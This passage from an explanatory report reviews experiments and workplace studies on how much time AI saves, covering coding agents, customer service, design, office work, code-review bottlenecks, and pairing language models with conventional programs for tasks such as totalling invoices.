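METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot with a different design. The researchers gave everyone the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

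Participants couldn't choose their jobs, and nobody had to work without AI, so this design removes the main reasons people avoided the second trial. But it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI. The job also has an unusually clear measure of success, since anyone can time a script, though someone still has to confirm that the faster version trains the model equally well. The gap between two models may be smaller on work where progress is harder to see.

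### Customer service at Alibaba

Outside programming, a much larger trial took place at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer service workers with less than a year in the job, who used text chat to handle complaints about things like refunds and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

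The trial covered about 2.56 million chats. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. Average customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and access to the assistant did not significantly change that share.

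These figures are averages over all chats by workers who had the assistant, although they used its suggestions in only about a fifth of them. To estimate the effect of using it, economists divide:

effect of use = effect of access / increase in the share of chats that use it

The increase was roughly 23 percentage points, so the 0.042-point rise in ratings corresponds to about 0.18 points for a worker who went from never using the assistant to always using it. By the same calculation, chats would be about 4% shorter. The method assumes that suggestions have no effect when workers ignore them. Ni and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at workers who had access but never used the assistant, and found no significant change in their results.

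The saving was small partly because identifying the problem took only about 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Even an instant, perfect diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Cutting a minute from a chat would also save less than a minute of labour, because workers handled two or three chats at once.

Company rules determined which refunds and exchanges workers could offer, and the assistant didn't change those rules, so the rate of repeat contacts could have stayed the same even if the suggestions were good. Customers got a quicker and more pleasant conversation, but it was no more likely to solve their problem, which a trial that measured only speed and ratings would not have shown.

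The effects of access also differed widely between workers, which the averages don't show. Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five groups by the customer ratings they had received before the trial. The table gives the effects for each group, with a dash where there was no statistically significant change.

| Earlier customer ratings | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contacts within three days |
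|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −5.9% | +0.81 | – |
| Second fifth | – | +0.19 | – |
| Middle fifth | −2.3% | +0.08 | – |
| Fourth fifth | – | – | – |
| Highest fifth | – | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The best workers did worse with the assistant, and Ni and colleagues think this was because it disrupted routines that already worked well. When these workers used it, they spent more time away in other chats, took about 9% longer to reply, and had more customers returning within ten minutes. Trust in bad suggestions seems a less likely cause, because the best workers used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated group, and its diagnoses did not seem less accurate in the best workers' chats. The disruption explanation is tentative, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistant but not the switching between chats.

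### Design tasks at Figma

The design software company Figma tested its own AI tool, Figma Make, which produces an interactive design from a written request (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*). An outside research firm recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but don't usually design them. Half of each group could use the tool.

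Everyone started from the same social media app and tried to reproduce three changes shown in pictures: a dark version of the screen, an extra item in a settings menu, and a comment panel that opened when someone clicked an icon. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the result matched the picture.

| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the dark version | 98% | 88% |
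| Finished the menu item | 96% | 86% |
| Finished the comment panel | 90% | 56% |
| Effect of the tool on finishing the panel | +2 points (not significant) | +38 points |
| Time saved over all three tasks | 7.5 minutes (17%) | 22.8 minutes (35%) |

The first three rows combine people who had the tool with people who didn't. For product managers, a 38-point difference around an average of 56% means that roughly 37% finished the comment panel by hand and 75% with the tool. That is a bigger change than any time saved, since many of them could not finish the task in the session without the tool.

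Among people who finished, the tool saved about 20% of the time if each task counts equally, and 27% of the total time. The second figure is higher because the comment panel took the longest and had the largest saving. For designers alone, the evidence of a saving is borderline. One statistical model gives the 17% in the table, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Another estimates a saving of only three minutes, which could easily be chance. Stewart and colleagues conclude that designers had no significant overall saving, although those who finished the comment panel were about 26% faster with the tool.

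Measuring time only for people who finished can bias the comparison, even with random assignment. If the tool helps weaker product managers finish the comment panel, their slow times count toward the AI group's average, while people of similar ability in the other group don't finish and are left out. This would make the tool look less useful than it was. For designers, the bias may go the other way on the two easier tasks, where slightly fewer finished with the tool, though those differences could be due to chance.

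All four researchers work for Figma, but the finding about professional designers does little to promote the company's products. A bigger limitation is that every participant had a picture of the right answer, whereas designers usually have to work out what the finished screen should look like and then persuade other people to accept it.

### Business writing and the "jagged frontier"

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) measured quality. In late 2025, the researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents about a business problem and write an email to their boss explaining its cause and proposing a solution. Participants could earn more for better work, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant running GPT-4.1.

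AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for more educated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means a typical less educated participant with AI did better than about 89% of similar participants without it. AI narrowed the gap between the two groups by three-quarters.

People who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even when they put little time and effort into the task. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did no worse than the others, and the less educated group did slightly better. Among people who had relied heavily on AI, only those who had also worked hard on the task did much better.

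An older experiment found that such gains do not always carry over to similar tasks. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave a language model to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks within the model's abilities, worked 25.1% faster on them and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. But on another task that looked similar, consultants with AI gave more wrong answers than those without it.

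Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged technological frontier". Their journal article came out in 2026, but the models they tested are three years old, and current ones could probably do many of the tasks that the older ones couldn't. The experiment is still evidence that skilled professionals didn't reliably notice when they had crossed the boundary. Someone who had tested the model only on tasks it could do would have had good reason to trust it on the ones it couldn't.

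### What each experiment counted

Results as different as "56% less time" and "19% more time" can both be right, because researchers stop timing at different points and judge the work by different standards. The table adds two experiments to those above. In the first, a 2023 study summarised by Becker and colleagues, Peng and colleagues had developers write a simple web server that had to pass automatic tests. In the second, summarised by Cruces and colleagues, Otis and colleagues gave business owners in Kenya an AI adviser.

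| Work | What the researchers counted | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple web server | Time until the code was finished, with tests on view | 56% less time |
| Open-source programming, early 2025 | Time to finished work, including changes after review | 19% more time |
| Matching a finished design | Time until a moderator accepted it | About 20% less time |
| Customer service chats | Length of the chat | 1.1% less time |
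| | Customers who came back within three days | No significant change |
| Consulting, tasks within the model's abilities | Speed and graded quality | 25% faster, over 40% better |
| Business email in Argentina | Graded quality | 0.83 to 1.24 standard deviations better |
| Running a small business in Kenya | Revenue and profit | No significant average change |

The benefits look larger when researchers measure a piece of work than when they measure its consequences. In the Argentine trial, no boss acted on the email, so a plausible but mistaken proposal could only lose marks. The Kenyan owners' decisions affected their actual businesses. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from the AI adviser, while those who had been doing badly lost.

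These later measures are also harder to change. A shop's profit depends on rent, competitors and the weather as well as on advice, so useful advice might have no visible effect on it. Finding no significant change in profit is therefore weaker evidence against AI than measuring a slowdown on a specific job.

Even accepted work can cause problems later. Stewart and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, which found that programming with Cursor's agent made tasks faster at first but produced worse code, which slowed down later work. METR's first trial would not have measured such problems, although the projects' strict reviews probably prevented many of them. The trial also didn't count the time reviewers spent on the code, so if AI makes a colleague's review longer, that extra time doesn't appear in the developer's hours.

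### Did tasks that are cheap to check show larger gains?

If checking cancels out the time AI saves, AI should help most where checking is quick. Some of the results fit this prediction. The web server task had automatic tests, and AI cut the time by more than half. The design tasks came with a picture of the right answer, and the tool saved about a fifth of the time. Experienced developers had to read code line by line to see whether it suited a large project, and AI slowed them down.

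But these experiments also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the gap without any difference in checking. The web server was a small new program of a kind that probably appears often in training data, as Becker and colleagues point out, while METR's developers were changing huge existing programs that they knew so well they needed little help.

Some results don't fit the pattern, because a quick check doesn't help much if the model takes over only a small part of the task. A customer service worker can read a two-line suggestion in seconds, yet chats became only about 1% shorter. All three design tasks used the same kind of check, but the tool saved 32% of the time on the comment panel and had no clear effect on the dark version. The comment panel was a longer task, with more work for the tool to take over.

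METR's first trial also shows why checking is hard to measure separately. The 9% figure covers both reading the AI's output and repairing it, and some of the testing developers did on jobs with AI may have been checking too. Developers also test code they write themselves, so only the extra testing results from using AI.

None of these experiments randomly varied both access to AI and ease of checking, as a direct test would require. Researchers could take one set of programming jobs, allow AI on half of them, and supply ready-made tests for half of each group. If the tests sped up work with AI more than work by hand, easier checking would be the likely reason.

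## Evidence from workplaces

When a programmer finishes a code change an hour early, her company saves the full hour only if nobody else has to spend extra time reviewing or repairing it. Experiments that time one person on one task rarely detect this extra work. To include it, researchers have to follow work through a whole organisation, where they usually can't decide who gets AI.

### Coding agents at 718 firms

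*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It separates coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, from coding agents, which work more independently.

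Firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. Suppose programmers at firm A submit 100 changes a week before adoption and 130 afterwards, while firm B, which doesn't have the tool, goes from 100 to 107 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 7 = 23 changes a week. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences.

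The main assumption is that firm A would have grown like firm B if it hadn't adopted the agent. That would be false if firms tended to buy agents just as they started a big new product, because they would have written more code anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which probably has little to do with its growth. The argument is reasonable, but a well-run firm might both approve agents faster and improve faster, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

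| What the researchers counted | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished work | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work in Jira, a program that many firms use to track tasks. They counted resolved issues (pieces of work whose code is already in use) and completed epics (whole projects or features). The effects on code are averages across whole firms, including engineers who never opened the new tools, so the effect on a regular user could be larger.

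The headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) overstates the evidence. The August estimates show that finished work grew much less than the amount of code did, but they are consistent with a 10% increase in finished work, which most firms would welcome.

One possible explanation is that issues had become bigger, so counting them understated the growth. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no significant effect on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so substantial cuts to engineering staff remain possible.

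### Why reviews took longer

At most software firms, a colleague has to approve a pull request before it is merged into the product. According to an Ars Technica article that Slashdot quotes, the average time between submission and merging rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%.

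The longer wait is weak evidence of poor quality, because a queue gets longer when more work arrives, even if the work is just as good. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying review times,

average time to approval = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a team can review 100 pull requests a week and receives 70. The average time is 1/30 of a week. If arrivals rise by 23%, to about 86, the average time more than doubles, to 1/14 of a week. Real firms can shift people to reviewing, and the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, which may be one reason the actual delay grew less than in this example.

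Comments and requests for changes are better evidence, since a queue alone doesn't produce them. But part of the increase may come from larger submissions. Jellyfish found in earlier research that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average. If comments rise in proportion to code, the extra code would account for about half of the 35% increase. Reviewers may also read code more sceptically when they know an agent wrote it.

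*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers and authors went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That difference is noticeable but small compared with a near-doubling of change requests. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found bigger differences between five coding agents than between agents and people.

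### The November revision

Chen and Stratton revised their paper on 14 November 2026, using data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results, which cover 655 firms and 445 million events.

| Effect of coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
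| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the top of the range in the August version. Better agents, more experience with them and the different set of firms could each have contributed to the increase. The estimate is still uncertain, but if it is right, resolved issues grew by a bit more than a third as much as pull requests, and the popular claim that agents produce no extra software is already out of date.

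The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% in the new version. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. A longer queue explains the longer wait more easily than the longer reviews, so reviewers probably had more to do on each change.

Firms appear to have moved labour from writing code to checking it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour on coding fell by 22.7% while labour on review rose by 43.4%. A firm that had been spending 300 hours a week on coding and 100 on review would spend 68 fewer hours on coding and 43 more on review. It would save 25 hours overall, in addition to any extra work it finished.

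The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were approving AI code without reading it properly. He took this result as evidence that he was wrong and that reviewers were catching the additional problems. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the code had been sound all along and reviewers were overcautious. Bug reports are also a poor measure of serious failures such as outages, and the study has no data on those.

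Firms can't easily remove the bottleneck by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. They could use AI reviewers instead. About 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI handled only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments. Its advice also seems less useful on average. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people.

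Engineers describe a similar problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey and had a commercial interest in that answer, but the Jellyfish records support it.

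### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern with different data. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to find out when each developer first used an AI tool.

Demirer and colleagues matched each new AI user with a developer who had been about equally active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing the new users with developers who appeared not to be using AI at the time would have been misleading, since many of those developers were probably using it privately. The drawback is that anything else that changed during the year can look like an effect of AI. Developers may also try a new tool just when they are starting a busy project. To check for this, the researchers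 ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI and confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

The table shows their estimates for someone who has adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
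| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The release figure doesn't include any contribution from agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect for those agents because those agents can't release software directly.

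Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from stage to stage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. If the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by only 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling of this kind.

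A release can also be of little use. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. They found that more new products had appeared since mid-2025, but that total use of new products in their first three months had not grown. The new products may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

The 30% increase in releases is well above the increase in finished work at the Jellyfish firms, but the studies measure different things. Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on individuals who chose to use the tools, and many GitHub projects have one author who doesn't need anyone's approval. Chen and Stratton estimate the effect on whole firms, where most changes have to go through colleagues. Someone writing a script for personal use is more like the individuals Demirer and colleagues studied.

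### Office work in Denmark and Britain

Software firms have unusually detailed records of each step of their work, but for other occupations, economists have to look for effects in pay and working hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to government records. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to help, including teachers, accountants, journalists and customer support workers.

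Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour a week. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and recorded hours between workers who did and didn't adopt chatbots, and between workplaces that did and didn't encourage them. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

The reported hour of saved time may be real despite this result. An accountant on a fixed salary who finishes an hour early has the same pay and contracted hours, and can spend that hour on other work that payroll records don't capture. The study does rule out a large, quick effect on pay or hours from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Those tools were much weaker than current agents, so the 3% is a poor guide to late 2026.

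A British government trial measured quality as well as time. Between October and December 2024, the Department for Business and Trade gave its staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. Most licences went to volunteers. The evaluators asked users to keep diaries and watched some people do the same tasks, some with the assistant and others without it.

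| Task | Speed with the assistant | Quality with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

Too few people took part in the observed tasks to give precise estimates. But in their diaries, users reported that the assistant saved time on data analysis, the task on which the observed users were slower and less accurate. Any time spent correcting the slides afterwards would also reduce the seven minutes saved on them. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, though three months is a short time to detect such a change.

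### What workers say about their own time

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks. The sample came from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses, so it is less skewed towards AI enthusiasts than an open online poll would be.

Workers said AI saved time on 37% of tasks when it did part of the work, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. In both cases, roughly one task in six took longer than before, so workers reported no change for nearly half of the tasks that AI did in part. These answers fit the view that AI saves little time on much everyday work, but they also show that it helps with a large minority of tasks. Some tasks may have taken longer because workers did more, or did it better.

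Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a "minor edit" could be a friendlier greeting or the correction of a total that was wrong by £10,000, and an output used unchanged may contain an error that nobody noticed. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between how much people edited the output and whether they saved time. One reason might be that people often spend time checking an output without changing it.

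METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. For questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

These figures probably overstate the benefit to technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's staff reviewed seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although METR's own trial from that period found that experienced programmers were slower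 with it.

Workday, which sells business software with AI features, published a survey in which 37% of the time saved with AI went on rework. The figure rests on employees' estimates of both the time saved and the time spent on rework. If the figure is right, a worker who saves five hours a week loses 1.9 of them to rework and keeps 3.1, so AI is still worth using. But the percentage is sensitive to errors in the estimate of time saved. If the worker really saved only two and a half hours, and the 1.9 hours of rework is correct, rework takes up three-quarters of the saving.

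### Work passed on to colleagues

A worker's own estimate leaves out the time other people lose because of the output. Niederhoffer and colleagues, at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, brought the word "workslop" to wide attention in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a September 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review*. They use it for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward, such as a polished ten-page report that doesn't answer the client's question.

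In a survey of 1,150 full-time American workers, 40% said they had received workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, in the previous month. They estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. If the sender saved an hour by letting a model write a report, the sender can truthfully say so, even though the organisation loses nearly an hour overall.

The survey doesn't show how common such losses are overall. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and they may remember the worst cases best. People also sent each other padded reports and confusing slides before language models existed, and the survey has no figure from that time for comparison. It also doesn't count the useful AI-assisted work that recipients never suspected. BetterUp sells services meant to improve how people work together, so it benefits if employers worry about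 the problem.

Programmers report similar problems. According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that engineers sometimes end up helping colleagues finish software that AI left incomplete. Some open-source projects have also received more low-quality AI-written submissions, which take up their main developers' time.

### How the measurements can all be right

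AI is reported to make technical workers three times as fast, save Danish office workers 3% of their time and have a borderline effect on what software firms finish. These results could all be correct because they measure different quantities.

A large time saving on one task can be a small share of the working week. If AI cuts the time for tasks that take up 12% of a person's working hours by a quarter, it saves 3% of the week. An experiment on one of those tasks would measure a 25% saving, while a survey about the whole job would measure 3%.

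Speed can also rise much more than value, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, and 10 hours using AI to make things that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, all this work would have taken 120 hours, so the speed-up is threefold. If the extra items are worth only 26 hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 56 hours of ordinary work, or 1.4 times as much as a 40-hour week without AI.

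Individual gains may then not show up in a firm's output. A programmer who saves eight hours on coding might spend four of them reviewing her colleagues' additional code and the other four improving tests or tidying old code. Her coding is faster, but the number of finished features stays the same. Jellyfish suggests that firms also tend to use AI for low-risk work such as old bugs, and that it may be too early to see some benefits. The tests might prevent failures next year, and poorly understood code might slow later work, but counting the features finished now would miss both effects.

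Some disagreements arise because people misjudge the effect. In METR's first trial, the developers estimated the same quantity that the researchers measured, on the same tasks, and got the direction of the effect wrong. The British civil servants may have made the same mistake in their diaries, although the diaries covered their ordinary data analysis and the observers watched a set task.

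## Combining language models with conventional programs

People can ask a language model for a formula or script instead of a total, test it once, and let a conventional program do the sums from then on. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument that language models save little time, because that argument depends on people having to check each output.

### Three ways to total 1,000 invoices

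Suppose a company wants to sort 1,000 invoices by supplier and add up what it owes each one.

With a direct answer, the model reads the invoices and writes the totals itself.

With tool calling, the model writes a short request that names a tool and gives its inputs, called arguments. For example, it might request the sum of the "amount" column in a file. Other software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which writes the reply. If the task is monthly, the model repeats this whole process each month.

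The model can write a reusable program once. Someone tests it on invoices whose totals they already know, and the company then runs it every month without the model.

| Possible error | Direct answer | Tool calling | Reusable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up wrongly | On any run | Gone, if the tool does the sum | Gone, once tested |
| Misreading the request, such as including VAT when the user wanted it left out | On any run | On any run | Built into the program until a test reveals it |
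| Choosing the wrong tool or arguments | Does not arise | On any run | Built into the program until a test reveals it |
| Misreading an invoice | On any run | On any run, if the model reads the invoices | On layouts that nobody tested |
| Giving a different answer next time | Yes | Yes | No |

The program applies the same rules to every invoice, so if it finds the amount on a supplier's standard invoice in a test, it will find the amount on later invoices with that layout. A model that reads one invoice correctly may still misread the next.

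### What tool calling fixes

Language models can avoid arithmetic errors by running code. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script. Anthropic also recommends code, saying that sorting a list by generating tokens is far less efficient than running a sorting algorithm, and that many applications need "the deterministic reliability that only code can provide". Its Claude models can use "skills", which bundle instructions with ready-made scripts. A company can test such a script in advance, but the model still controls when it runs.

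A language model can also pass the wrong numbers to a correct tool. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested open models on copying lists of numbers into code. On average, the models copied 63% of the numbers correctly in lists of 100, but only 7% in lists of 500. No model copied a list of 300 or more numbers perfectly on any run. When the numbers are already in a file, a program that reads them directly avoids this problem.

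Models also choose wrong tools and arguments. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that the most common errors were unnecessary calls and calls that named the wrong tool or lacked information. Grok-4 had a lower refusal rate than Gemini 2.0 Thinking (3.7% versus 24.6%) but a higher wrong-tool rate (24.1% versus 8.0%). Argument errors were rarer in that benchmark, but *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most models regularly supplied arguments with incorrect values or types.

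Some of these mistakes produce an error message, which gives the model a chance to try again. On the investment-banking tasks in *BankerToolBench* (2026), the share of tool calls that returned an error ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the agents recovered from most of these errors. Those figures leave out calls that run normally but do the wrong thing. If the model adds up the column that includes VAT when the user wanted the one that excludes it, the tool returns a total with no error message. Tools also don't always help overall, as with the four GPT models that damaged documents more when they had tools.

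### A valid format can hold wrong values

Tool calls and invoice records have to follow a fixed format, or the next program can't read them. Providers can guarantee the format with constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that providers turn the required format, called a schema, into rules that exclude invalid tokens at each step. If the schema requires a number after "total", the model can't write "about four hundred", but it can still write 421 when the correct total is 412, because both are valid numbers.

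*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared tool calls with and without an enforced schema. Enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models, which produced valid calls every time without enforcement. *ExtractBench* found that enforcing large, deeply nested schemas could make results worse.

Language models can be much better at following a required format than at filling it with correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, followed the schema in 99.3% of its responses, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. The highest share of exactly correct values for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

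These scores exaggerate the errors somewhat. The scoring marks "United States" wrong if the answer key has "American", and it marks correct values wrong if they are in a different order. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and their company has its own model in the ranking. Even so, checking only that every invoice record has a supplier, a date and an amount would miss all the wrong values.

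A schema can cause errors too. If it requires a due date and an invoice doesn't have one, the model has to put something there, so the schema should allow a blank.

### Generated programs compared with a model call each time

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, compared the two approaches directly, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. One test had 400 tasks that required picking a function and extracting its arguments from a clearly worded request. Calling the model took 552 tokens per request. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens once and none afterwards, so the program became cheaper after

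9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests

For 1,000 requests, the model uses 57 times as many tokens as the program. At the prices the paper assumes, a million requests a month would cost $22,000 with the model and $555 with the program. Both figures include $500 for servers.

All 400 generated programs passed the checks for valid code and ran without crashing, but 16 (4%) gave wrong results. Only a comparison with known correct answers revealed the errors, so someone has to supply those answers, which need to cover awkward cases such as refunds. Trooskens and colleagues also measured repeatability by running identical inputs, which doesn't show how a program handles new ones.

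The other test used 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans, from hundreds of suppliers. It compared the model with a program that looked for fixed text patterns, such as a currency sign followed by digits, and with a fixed program that called the model only to read the fields.

| Method | Key fields exactly right | Line items right | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.0006 seconds |
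| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |
| Fixed program that calls the model | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds (median) |

The fixed patterns found only 9.2% of the currency amounts, so they would not work for totalling these invoices. The combined program was as accurate as the model on key fields and better on line items. But it still calls the model for every invoice, so the 57-fold saving doesn't apply. Its speed advantage is also doubtful for a large batch, because slow retries raised its mean time to 10.3 seconds.

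If the model reads amounts about as accurately as other key fields, roughly 200 of 1,000 would not match the right answer. Some of those may differ only in format, but a program that adds perfectly can't correct the rest.

### Let the program find the passage

Programs can handle more of a task if they only have to locate the answer. Suppose someone wants to know which companies in a collection of financial reports disclosed a "material weakness" in their controls. A program that searches for the phrase can wrongly count a report that says there was none. In *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes programs that return the relevant passage, and a model then reads it.

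Lin and colleagues tested this on six collections, including court opinions, financial filings and hurricane reports. Programs that produced the answer themselves were right 29% of the time. Programs that found the passage for a model to read were right 90% of the time, about the same as an agent that read every document in full (89%). Lin and colleagues estimate that answering one question about 1,000 documents this way would cost $0.20 to $3.43, compared with $206 to $2,338 for the agent. They extrapolated these figures from collections of 100 to 294 documents. For four of the collections, two AI labellers produced the answer key, and people checked only the answers on which the labellers disagreed.

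The most accurate method may not be reusable. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), coding agents got the best results by writing custom scripts, with up to three hours for each document. Commercial extraction services were less accurate but had lower, more predictable prices. If a script is written for only one document, the work of checking it can't be spread over later ones.

### When the inputs change

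*PACE* (2026) uses a model to work out the layout of a publisher's web pages, then extracts their content with a fixed program. This saves work because publishers use the same layout for many pages, but a redesign could break the program.

Suppose it takes an hour to test the invoice program on each new layout, and 30 seconds to check a model's reading of one invoice. Checking all 1,000 invoices takes a little over eight hours. Testing the program takes five hours if the invoices come from five suppliers with one layout each, and fifty hours if they come from fifty. Testing is quicker than checking only if each layout covers more than 120 invoices, though fewer per month are enough if the company uses the program for several months.

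Some of Lin and colleagues' results show how a program can fit its examples too closely. When an agent chose which rules to keep for the hurricane reports, accuracy was 91% on the documents it had learned from and 80% on the others. The full Scout system scored 88% and 87%, respectively. It uses a cheap model to check whether the passage contains enough information, and applies more rules if it doesn't.

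An invoice program can similarly stop and send an invoice to a person when the layout or currency is unfamiliar, or when the line items don't add up to the printed total. Trooskens and colleagues give an example from health insurance, in which a model reads a patient's notes and fixed rules decide whether to approve a drug. If the model reports a blood-sugar reading outside the range from 3 to 20, the program asks for human review. But if the model wrongly reports that the patient has type 2 diabetes, the program follows its rules and approves the drug.

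### Microsoft's advice for Excel

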